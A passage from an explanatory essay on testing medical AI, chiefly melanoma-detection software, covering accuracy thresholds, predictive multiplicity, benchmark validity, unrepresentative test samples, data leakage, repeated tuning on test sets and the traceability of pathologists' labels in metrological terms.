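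NICE, which advises England's health service on new technologies, weighed such results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In one study, the AI system DERM found 96.0% of cancers, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. But it correctly cleared only 45.0% of the other lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. Each figure has a confidence interval, but whether DERM did better or worse overall depends on how much an unnecessary referral matters.

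### Deciding what to measure and what is enough

Even the number of missed melanomas depends on how a miss is defined. NHS England counted 59 misses, but DERM had labelled 19 of those lesions as other suspicious conditions, so a dermatologist would have reviewed them anyway. Counting these 19 as detected raises DERM's sensitivity from 92.9% to 95.2%, above the reported 95% interval of 91.0% to 94.6%. For a fair comparison, harmless lesions that DERM labelled as other suspicious conditions would then also have to count as false alarms. NHS England kept the stricter definition for consistency with its review of dermatologists.

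Developers often choose test cases by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of properties such as sex or age the same in the test set as in the full dataset. The more properties they include, the fewer cases fall in each combination. With two sexes, six skin types and four age bands, the company's 400 melanomas would average about eight per group. If the software found seven of eight in one group, the Wilson interval would run from 0.53 to 0.98. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that developers often settle for matching each property separately, and may then overlook poor performance in a combined group such as black women. The provider has to decide which groups' results justify the cost of collecting more data.

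The provider must still set the threshold. A natural approach is to require the software to do as well as a person, but the provider must then decide whether that means an average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while software that assists a general practitioner might reasonably do less well.

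NHS England suggests a target of 99% for negative predictive value, based on the 98.9% that dermatologists achieved in two studies totalling 1,714 lesions. DERM would have met this target even if it had missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, a sensitivity of only 67.5%, as long as it cleared the same 26,885 harmless lesions. NHS England warns against treating the target as fixed and recommends looking at sensitivity and specificity as well.

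A threshold for sensitivity would be easier to interpret, but somebody still has to choose it. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that a version called DERM+ identified 93.7% of melanomas in a recent study, which would meet a requirement of 0.90 but not one of 0.95. The stricter requirement would allow 50 missed melanomas per thousand instead of 100, and testing the software cannot determine which number society should accept.

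### Equal accuracy, different patients

Suppose the melanoma company trains a second version of its software, which also finds 372 of the 400 melanomas. Both versions have a sensitivity of 0.93 and the same interval, but the 28 melanomas that each misses may be different. If none are the same, the versions disagree about 56 of the 400, or 14%. A patient whose melanoma only the first version misses might fairly ask why the company didn't sell the second.

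Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions about the same individual, which is known as predictive multiplicity. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should measure it. They read the AI Act's phrase "specific persons" as covering individuals as well as groups.

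Their method starts with the best model the developer can find. The developer then trains many alternatives, varying both the settings and the training data, and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen margin ε of the best. For each person x, the conflict ratio is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀)/(n₁ + n₀)

where n₁ is the number of models that predict "yes" and n₀ the number that predict "no". If 70 of 100 models flag a lesion and 30 do not, its conflict ratio is 0.3. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It requires no reference label, so a clinic could calculate it for a new patient. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen value δ.

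Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including compas, which records whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years. With 500 decision trees of similar quality, about 48% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one tree. An exhaustive search found more than two million such trees, but the share rose only to 52%. A few hundred models may therefore be enough to find most of the people affected, at least for simple decision trees. Varying the training data was important because, in an artificial dataset where half the cases were impossible to predict, models trained on identical data agreed with one another far too often.

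One tree in two million predicting differently is enough to count as a conflict, so the 52% does not mean that half the predictions were arbitrary. The results also depend on the margin, ε. In an experiment on employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and ε was 0.1, so a model right only 68% of the time still counted as comparable. Models can also agree and all be wrong. If every version of the melanoma software misses a rare type of melanoma, the conflict ratio for those patients will be zero.

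The legal argument is also open to dispute. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the "specific persons", and that their advice that deployers involve a human when conflict is high goes beyond current obligations. But their central point doesn't depend on the law. An interval for average sensitivity, however narrow, does not show which patients would have received a different answer from an equally good model.

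### Whether the test captures the ability it names

All this assumes that the company wants to test the ability to find melanomas in the photographs. Suppose nurses had drawn ink circles around the most suspicious lesions before photographing them. Software that had learned to recognise ink could find 372 of 400 melanomas, and the interval would still be correct. The test would have poor construct validity, meaning that its score would be weak evidence of the ability it is supposed to represent.

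The idea comes from psychological testing and matters most for abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as "reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark developers deal with it. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed.

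Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. The 16% figure for papers that reported any statistics also comes from this review, so benchmark developers neglect intervals even more than validity.

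These percentages are somewhat rough. Two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, Bean and colleagues give a good example of how a reused test can mislead. Some benchmarks take questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and adding more AIME questions would narrow the interval without fixing this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient".

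Construct validity can be tested with data. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, so the two groups may not measure separate abilities. The format of the questions and scoring predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the named ability did.

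The most awkward result for regulators concerns BBQ, a benchmark of social bias whose accuracy score may partly measure reasoning. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A company could report it with a narrow interval and still have shown mainly that its model reasons well.

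Such correlations need careful interpretation. Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and that two bias benchmarks may disagree because bias takes several forms rather than because either is badly made. This is less of a problem for the melanoma software than for a language model, because finding melanomas is a much clearer ability than being unbiased.

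### What metrology leaves to others

A metrologist can accept much of this, because metrologists never claimed to choose the requirement. In its guide to conformity assessment, JCGM calls the choice of tolerance limits and acceptance limits "business or policy decisions" and places them outside the guide's scope. It also says that designing a satisfactory assessment is "often not a purely technical exercise". If the goal is to minimise cost and a suitable economic model is available, the rest can be calculated. Similarly, once a health service has settled on a value for the factor U, anyone can work out from the counts whether DERM is worth using.

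This largely answers the objection about thresholds. A laboratory that measures mercury in waste water doesn't decide how much mercury is safe, and nobody considers that a flaw in its uncertainty statement. But a legislator or regulator has usually set the mercury limit, whereas the AI Act leaves most providers to choose their own threshold and then judge whether they have met it. A provider could therefore follow JCGM's guide perfectly with a threshold chosen to suit its product.

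Metrologists address the choice of metric by requiring the measurand to be defined before anyone evaluates its uncertainty. This would have prevented the confusion over 99.8%, since "negative predictive value for melanoma among urgent referrals" is hard to mistake for accuracy. It would also have required the tester to say whether the 19 reviewed lesions counted as misses. But a clearly defined measurand can still be the wrong one. A provider could define overall accuracy in full detail and measure it to within half a percentage point, and software that never reports melanoma would still get the higher score.

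Predictive multiplicity and construct validity are harder to handle within metrology. The uncertainty budget covers the average sensitivity of one finished product, so it excludes the predictions of other models, and a provider would have to report a conflict ratio as a separate result. As for construct validity, a metrologist can define the measurand as the score on a bias benchmark, but the GUM has no procedure for checking whether that score reflects bias, and Desai and colleagues had to take their procedure from the social sciences.

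Intervals are still necessary. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that a provider must estimate uncertainty correctly, and NICE relied on intervals when it assessed DERM. In two studies, DERM's interval for sensitivity overlapped with that of dermatologists. The committee concluded that there was no evidence DERM was less sensitive, but also that neither study had tested whether the two were equivalent. The intervals could not determine whether DERM should be used, or on what conditions. The committee decided that hospitals may use it for three years while the company collects more evidence, and that a healthcare professional must review the results of patients with black or brown skin.

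## Whether test data represent the conditions of use

The intervals of sampling theory assume a random sample from the population, but the melanoma company used what statisticians call a convenience sample. It asked hospitals it already knew for photographs they already had, whereas other clinics will use the software on future patients. Most AI test sets are also convenience samples.

The hospitals may have supplied unusual cases, or conditions may change between the test and use. The training data may include some of the test photographs. The company may also have scored so many versions on the same 400 photographs that the best score depends heavily on luck. A standard confidence interval accounts for none of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

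### Which cases get into a test set

Even a careful study selects its cases. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested an open-source AI system on skin lesions photographed during routine care at eight German university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. The study used one hospital's data to set the threshold for flagging a lesion. At the other seven, the system found 602 of 653 melanomas, a sensitivity of 0.922 (95% interval 0.900 to 0.942).

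The study included only lesions that dermatologists already suspected of being melanoma and that surgeons then removed. It therefore excluded melanomas that nobody suspected, for which a second opinion would have been most valuable. The hospitals also left out lesions near the eye and under the nails, and only 6 of the 1,716 patients had one of the two darkest skin types.

Selection matters because the system did better on some melanomas than on others. It found 547 of the 577 that were more than 6 mm across (0.948), but only 55 of the 76 smaller ones (0.724). Small melanomas made up 12% of the test set. At a clinic where they made up 30%, the same two rates would give a sensitivity of

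0.30 × 0.724 + 0.70 × 0.948 = 0.88

The system would fall below 0.90 at any clinic where more than about 21% of melanomas were small. Such a clinic is plausible, since the main purpose of this software is early detection.

### How chemists evaluate uncertainty from sampling

Analytical chemists have a similar problem with physical material. A laboratory can measure the nitrate in ten heads of lettuce very precisely, but a food inspector wants to know the level in the whole greenhouse bay, which may hold 12,000 heads or more. Chemists call the bay the sampling target, the material that the sample should represent. Eurachem/CITAC's *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2019) warns that the laboratory and its customer may have different measurands in mind. An analyst who writes "± U" may be referring to the concentration in the laboratory sample, while the customer assumes the figure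 covers the whole batch.

The guide's main tool is the duplicate method. A sampler chooses at least eight targets and takes two samples from each, and the laboratory analyses every sample twice. The sampler has to follow the sampling instructions again from the start for the second sample, because splitting one sample in half would hide most of the variation. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Duplicate Method for the estimation of measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2009) describes the procedure for lettuce. The sampler picks ten heads along a W-shaped path through the bay, then takes the duplicate along a W that starts at a different point and faces a different direction.

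Two analyses of one sample differ because of the laboratory. Two samples from one bay also differ because of the sampling. A statistical technique called analysis of variance separates the two effects, which combine in the usual way:

s_meas² = s_sampling² + s_analytical²

Ramsey (2025) reports results for eight bays in a talk, *Validation of Measurement Procedures that Include Sampling (VaMPIS)*. In one bay, two analyses of the first sample gave 5,708 and 5,903 mg of nitrate per kilogram, and two analyses of the second gave 4,061 and 3,782. The EU limit was 4,500, so the first sample would have put the crop well over the limit and the second would have put it under. Across all eight bays, the standard deviation was 319 mg/kg for sampling and 168 mg/kg for analysis, so sampling caused 78% of the variance. The expanded uncertainty was 16% of the measured value, compared with 7.6% for the analysis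 alone. Picking 40 heads instead of 10 reduced the expanded uncertainty from 16% to 11%.

The duplicate method cannot detect sampling bias. A sampler who always avoids the muddy end of the bay will avoid it both times, and her duplicates may agree very well. Finding such bias requires several people to sample the same target. Ramsey reports that when nine samplers did this for the moisture in 200 tons of butter, the expanded uncertainty rose from 0.39% to 0.87%. It was still 0.69% when two samplers whose results looked doubtful were left out.

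An AI tester could copy this design by having eight or more hospitals each collect two separate sets of photographs under the same recruitment rules. The spread in results between a hospital's two sets would show how much depends on which patients came in and how the staff applied the rules. Any further spread between hospitals would go in the hospital row of the uncertainty budget. Several teams would have to recruit independently to expose a bias like the one from the muddy end of the bay.

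Eurachem/CITAC adds that an estimate of sampling uncertainty for one batch does not automatically apply to the next, because the next batch may be more uneven. Similarly, if a company has tested its software at five hospitals, its estimate of uncertainty does not automatically apply to a sixth.

### The average hospital and the next hospital

The melanoma software's uncertainty budget gave 0.013 for differences between hospitals. Suppose that five hospitals supplied equal numbers of photographs, and that the software's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the five are typical, the standard uncertainty of the average over all such hospitals is

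0.03/√5 = 0.013

A clinic that is thinking of buying the software wants to know how well it will work there. The clinic's own sensitivity may be above or below the average, and the average is itself uncertain, so the two variances add:

√(0.03² + 0.03²/5) = 0.033

Testing at more hospitals helps much more with the average than with the next hospital:

| Hospitals tested | Uncertainty for the average | Uncertainty for the next hospital |
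|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.030 |

With the sampling and label components included, the expanded uncertainty is 0.040 for the average sensitivity and 0.072 for the next hospital's. The lower end of the interval is 0.890 for the average and 0.858 for the next hospital. The upper end for the next hospital is slightly above 1, so the normal approximation is crude here. Assuming a normal distribution, about one hospital in six would have a sensitivity below 0.90 even if the average were exactly 0.93.

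The requirement of 0.90 most naturally refers to the average over the intended patients, as does the AI Act's wording on expected accuracy, so a conformity claim needs the uncertainty of 0.013. If a regulator demanded 0.90 at every hospital, the claim would need the uncertainty of 0.033, and the company would be unlikely to meet the requirement. Clinics read the instructions for use to find out what to expect from their own patients, so a careful provider would also give the wider interval there.

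The calculation treats the standard deviation of 0.03 as known, but five hospitals are too few to estimate it well. With 80 melanomas at each, chance alone would give the observed sensitivities a standard deviation of about 0.028, nearly as large as that of the true differences. Even with unlimited patients at each hospital, an estimate of 0.03 would have a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.086.

The German study shows how hard this is with real data:

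| Hospital | Melanomas found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 of 245 | 0.914 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 49 of 55 | 0.891 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 35 of 39 | 0.897 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 118 of 123 | 0.959 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 28 of 31 | 0.903 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 59 of 67 | 0.881 | 0.661 |
| 7 | 89 of 93 | 0.957 | 0.687 |

(The table that Heinlein and colleagues published seems to give three hospitals one another's melanoma counts. The counts here are the ones that fit their percentages and totals.)

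The sensitivities range from 0.881 to 0.959, but chance would quite often produce a spread this large with so few melanomas per hospital. The results are compatible with no true differences in sensitivity between hospitals, and also with true sensitivities that have a standard deviation of 0.03. The specificities vary far more than chance would explain, though the lowest comes from only 27 harmless lesions.

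The two kinds of uncertainty are much easier to tell apart with hundreds of sites. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* examines QRISK2, which predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease, at 364 general practices. It uses the C statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide. A doctor who saw only the first interval would greatly overestimate how precisely the model's performance at her own practice could be predicted.

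### Change between test and use

Makers of measuring instruments specify rated operating conditions, under which the instrument should perform as designed. If a laboratory balance is rated for temperatures between 10 °C and 30 °C, anyone who uses it in a cold store cannot rely on the maker's figures. An AI system's intended purpose similarly limits the provider's claim to certain users, patients and equipment. Under the AI Act, the provider must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

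AI developers often don't know which conditions matter. Engineers know that temperature affects a balance, so they can test one at both ends of its temperature range. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe an AI model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a C statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied more on how hospitals handle patients than on the bones themselves. A developer would probably not think to list the priority of the doctor's order among the operating conditions.

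External validation, the usual way to look for such problems, tests a finished model on data from somewhere new. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 included a test at a new hospital. On average, the C statistic fell by 0.037. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

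Skin-image models can lose much more accuracy. In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) trained six models on the public HAM10000 collection and tested them on 15,172 images from a Barcelona hospital. Balanced accuracy, the share of images classified correctly in each diagnostic class, averaged across classes, was 66% to 70% on HAM10000 and 25 points lower on the hospital images. Between the same two collections, the share of melanomas found by the small model in *NeuroPlast* fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

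Both are research models, and one with a sensitivity of 45.2% would never have reached the market. The open-source system in the German study was trained on more than 58,000 lesions and performed well at hospitals outside its training data. The Barcelona results therefore show how large the loss can be rather than the loss to expect from a typical product.

A good score on the original test data doesn't show whether a model will perform as well at a new hospital. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests medical prediction models built by AI agents. At a new hospital, the sepsis models kept only 41% to 63% of their original score, but the models for another intensive-care task kept nearly 100% at new hospitals. The agents rarely looked for weaknesses in their models, and checked performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments.

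The choice of metric can also hide a drop in performance. In Barcelona, the six skin models still had C statistics of 0.80 to 0.84, so they ranked cases fairly well even though many final classifications were wrong. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model whose sensitivity barely changed on a new group of older trauma patients (85% and 86%) while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A requirement for sensitivity alone would not have revealed the drop in specificity.

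Some of the decline may come from the patients rather than from a fault in the model. Patients are harder to rank by risk when their risks are similar. In a retest of 104 cardiovascular disease models cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the median C statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so these differences explained about a third of the loss. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) takes a related approach by matching patients at a new hospital to those in the original data. Knowing the cause helps a provider decide how to respond. If the new hospital has more small melanomas, the provider can warn clinics about them, but if the cause is an unfamiliar camera, the software may need retraining.

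Conditions also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its C statistic showed no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only that figure would have missed the growing overestimate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls this kind of gradual decline in performance "AI aging". The owner of a balance can check it for drift every morning with a standard weight, but the melanoma company would need a regular supply of new photographs with reliable labels.

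### Test cases in the training data

An AI system that was trained on a test case may recall the answer instead of working it out. Developers often let this happen by accident. HAM10000 has 10,015 images but only 7,470 different lesions, because doctors photographed some lesions more than once. A developer who splits the images at random will put some lesions in both the training set and the test set. According to Pınar and colleagues, this overlap raises apparent accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. Splitting the data by lesion prevents the overlap and takes almost no extra work.

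The melanoma company has a margin of only three percentage points. Suppose that 120 of its 400 photographs show lesions that also appear in the training data, and that the software gets all 120 right. It would then have found 252 of the other 280, a sensitivity of exactly 0.90, but the company's interval, calculated from all 400, would still be centred on 0.93.

Such leaks are harder to rule out for language models. Developers train them on vast amounts of text from the internet, where researchers publish many benchmarks, and often do not disclose which text they used. Schwartz and colleagues list leakage as one reason benchmark scores can be too high, but do not estimate how much it adds. An assessor who cannot inspect the training data has no simple way to correct the score.

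One answer is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme described in its road map (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE began with only these three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

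Keeping test data secret prevents leaks but does not make the data representative. If the melanoma company's 400 photographs had been secret, they would still have come from the same five hospitals. NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though it suggests that some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets.

### Repeated tuning on one test set

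A test set can also lose its value without any leak. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its software, scores them all on the same 400 photographs and sells the one with the highest score. A single version with a true sensitivity of 0.90 has a 2.4% chance of reaching 372. If all 20 versions have that sensitivity and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − 0.976²⁰ = 0.38

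Versions of one product tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower than 38%, but it could easily be several times 2.4%. The usual interval for 372 out of 400 assumes a single attempt.

Pınar and colleagues say that the best published results on HAM10000, mostly accuracies of 93% to 96%, each come from choosing whichever of several candidates scored highest on the data used for the final score. Their own first submission reported 0.918, and the published version, which used stricter methods, reports 0.770. They also changed several other things, including how they split the images, so this kind of selection can explain only part of the difference.

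The remedy is to choose the version and its threshold on one set of cases, then score that version once on another. Heinlein and colleagues did this for the threshold, which they set using data from the eighth hospital. The test logs that the AI Act requires could help an assessor check for this separation, provided the company records every version it scored. An assessor who finds 20 entries for the same 400 photographs has good reason to ask for a new test.

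### How far better testing can narrow the gap

Metrologists and statisticians can reply that these problems are a reason to improve the tests rather than to stop reporting intervals. The most direct improvement is probability sampling, in which every case in the target population has a known chance of selection. The company would draw hospitals at random from a list of those in its intended market and test the software on consecutive patients at each. Some hospitals would refuse, and before sales begin the company doesn't know exactly who its customers will be. But it could at least report which list it used and how many hospitals declined.

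Clinics can also test the software themselves. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model, and *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, calls for results by site as well as pooled averages. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) would help organisations build assessments around their own objectives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows what results by site can reveal, using an example with three centres and 200 examinations at each. When the training and test data both came from all three centres, accuracy was 93.0%. When the developer tested on each centre in turn after training on the other two, the results differed by 32 points between centres. Three centres are too few to show how the model would perform at a fourth.

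Local tests of melanoma software would be slow. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The eight German university hospitals collected 750 melanomas in about two years, roughly 47 per hospital per year, so even a university hospital would need about two years to reach 100. A small clinic could not realistically do this before buying the software, though several similar clinics could pool their cases.

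After release, a provider can monitor the software and adjust it to local conditions, which sometimes works very well. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a breast cancer model whose calibration slope, ideally 1, had an interval of 0.41 to 1.58 for a new country. After researchers adjusted the baseline risk for each country, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08. But when Pınar and colleagues used 961 of the Barcelona skin images to recalibrate their six models, the stated probabilities became more reliable for two models and less reliable for two others. A provider therefore has to test the adjusted version too.

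A fairly simple experiment would show how far such measures narrow the gap. Before release, several providers would each publish a 95% interval for their software's sensitivity at the next hospital. Independent testers would then measure it at, say, 30 hospitals drawn at random, and again a year or two later. They would count how many results fell outside the interval, after widening it to allow for the limited number of patients at each hospital. If the interval were sound, there would be a less than 2% chance of five or more of the 30 results falling outside it. Assessors could rely on the hospital row of an uncertainty budget if most products passed, and should insist on local tests if many failed. Existing studies cover too narrow a range of hospitals to settle this. Rockenschaub and colleagues found 84 intensive-care studies that included a test at a new hospital, and 70 of them used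 one or both of the same two American databases.

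## Whether reference labels can be made traceable

However a company recruits its patients, someone has to decide which of their lesions are melanomas, and the count of 372 is only as reliable as those decisions. The technician with the balance could rely on a chain of calibrations linking her reading to the kilogram. Metrologists disagree about whether a diagnosis can have a similar chain.

For labels, the relevant sense of "traceability" is the metrological one, the link from a result to a reference. Zeuner and Couvreur observe that people who work on AI mostly use the word for the ability to follow cause and effect inside the software.

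### From the kilogram to the balance

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. A national metrology institute uses that value to determine the mass of a metal standard, for instance with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. A calibration laboratory compares its reference weights with the institute's standard, then uses them to calibrate the working weights it takes to customers. The figures below are invented but realistic for a mass of 20 g.

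| Item | Compared with | Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| National standard | The institute's realisation of the kilogram | 0.003 mg |
| Reference weight | National standard | 0.008 mg |
| Working weight | Reference weight | 0.027 mg |
| Technician's balance | Working weight | 0.4 mg |

Each uncertainty in a traceability chain includes the one above it, so uncertainty grows down the chain. Anyone who doubts a link can repeat the comparison in another laboratory.

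This chain also ends in an agreement, because people chose the definition of the kilogram. But they agreed only on the unit, not on the mass of the technician's object, which she found by weighing it.

### The same chain for a melanoma

The label "melanoma" on one of the 400 photographs also has a history:

| Link | What makes the connection | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to lesion | Patient record | Somebody mixes up two lesions |
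| Lesion to slide | Biopsy, slicing and staining | The slices miss the cancer |
| Slide to diagnosis | A pathologist's reading | Another pathologist disagrees |
| Diagnoses to label | A consensus rule | Another rule gives another label |

Good records and laboratory practice can secure the first two links, though not perfectly. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes M-Path, an American study of how pathologists read skin biopsies. The study had 240 cases with one glass slide each, and the researchers asked participants to assume that the slide represented the whole lesion. That assumption is sensible in a study of disagreement between readers, but a company that labels a test set has to check it.

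The third link is much weaker. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls the pathologist's reading both the gold standard for melanoma and "a subjective medical art". According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, M-Path participants agreed only 50% of the time on severely abnormal moles and thin, early melanomas, but much more often on clearly harmless and clearly malignant lesions.

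Experts agree more when their diagnoses are sorted into shared categories. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* had 16 specialists diagnose 48 lesions, and researchers then sorted the diagnoses into the classes of a common scheme. The average weighted kappa was about 0.7. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists reviewed 121 lesions that other pathologists had already diagnosed, and kappa for melanoma was 0.48. The specialists changed five diagnoses from harmless mole to melanoma. These lesions came from a specialist referral unit, so they were probably harder to diagnose than average.

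The standard has also changed over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* recounts how pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 20-year-old cases without seeing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. Modern software tested against the older labels would have had a different measured sensitivity, even on identical slides.

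A consensus rule helps with some of this. If three pathologists each have an independent 10% chance of misreading a slide, the majority will be wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three pathologists each make independent mistakes on 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on about 3%. But if the profession is evenly divided on a borderline lesion, so that each pathologist has a 50% chance of calling it melanoma, the majority also has a 50% chance of calling it melanoma, however large the panel.

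The chain therefore stops at the reading of the slide. Pathologists have published criteria and their training to guide them, but no independent fact against which to check the diagnosis. Later events rarely help, because surgeons remove suspicious lesions, so nobody can observe whether those lesions would have spread. *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* (Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues, 2018) describes a reference value as either the true value, which nobody knows, or a conventional value assigned by agreement for a given purpose. A panel's label is a conventional value, but it depends on agreement about the answer in each individual case, whereas the kilogram depends on agreement about a unit.

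### Diagnoses in the metrologists' vocabulary

Metrologists call a property nominal if its values can only be the same or different, as with species or blood groups. The third edition of JCGM's vocabulary excludes such properties from measurement. Nordin and colleagues wrote parallel terms for them, in which a laboratory "examines" a nominal property instead of measuring it. An examination can be calibrated, as when somebody learns to identify birds from certified pictures and sounds. It can also be traceable, through a documented chain of such calibrations. A pathologist who trains on reference slides would fit this description fairly well.

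JCGM has adapted many of these terms for the fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*. The 2026 ISO/IEC draft has a new chapter with 20 entries on nominal properties, including ones for examination standards, calibration and traceability. In January 2026 JCGM decided to put the text to a six-month vote and accept only editorial changes. The ballot at ISO and the IEC closed on 14 July. The third edition applies until JCGM publishes the new one.

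The 2026 draft does not treat examination as measurement. In an earlier draft, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), the working group had widened the definition of metrology to include examinations because most national institutes already carry them out, but the 2026 draft returns to the old definition. One commenter wanted to go further and count nominal properties as quantities, which would have made the new chapter unnecessary. The working group refused because this would contradict "a century-long tradition".

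Melanoma may not even be a nominal property. The scheme M-Path used has five ordered classes, from harmless to clearly invasive, and the draft counts ordered properties as measurable quantities. This is of limited help because the distance between two classes has no meaning, so a tester cannot sensibly calculate the standard deviations that the GUM's arithmetic needs.

The sensitivity of 0.93 is a ratio of two counts, which ISO/IEC's draft treats as a quantity with the unit one, so a tester can state its uncertainty in the usual way. But the tester has no traceable value for the labels used to calculate the sensitivity.

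The term "examination uncertainty" in these documents can mislead readers, because it means an error rate. Nordin and colleagues define it as the fraction of values that differ from the reference, and JCGM decided to keep that definition for the fourth edition. The melanoma software misses 7% of the labelled melanomas, so its examination uncertainty on them is 0.07. This figure is unrelated to the expanded uncertainty of 0.040 in the uncertainty budget.

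### Certified reference materials

Laboratories can already buy reference materials with certified nominal properties. For example, the World Health Organization has a panel of human DNA for Factor V Leiden, a gene variant. Another example, from JCGM, is a fish powder certified as Atlantic halibut. Its DNA matches database sequences linked to authenticated specimens of the species.

ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024) describes metrological traceability as "inapplicable" to qualitative values, because the current definition covers only measurement results. It uses a documented chain of qualitative comparisons instead. Under its guidance, a producer can establish what a material is from its origin, measurements, or a combination of methods, and should check that the batch is uniform and stable. The certificate can express confidence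 in the value as a probability or on a verbal scale, provided the producer explains the scale.

These methods work well for halibut because a fish's species doesn't depend on who examines it, and DNA provides independent evidence of it. Melanoma has no equally decisive test. Molecular markers may support a diagnosis when a lesion is hard to classify as a mole or a melanoma, but the certificate for a set of skin photographs would still depend mainly on expert opinion.

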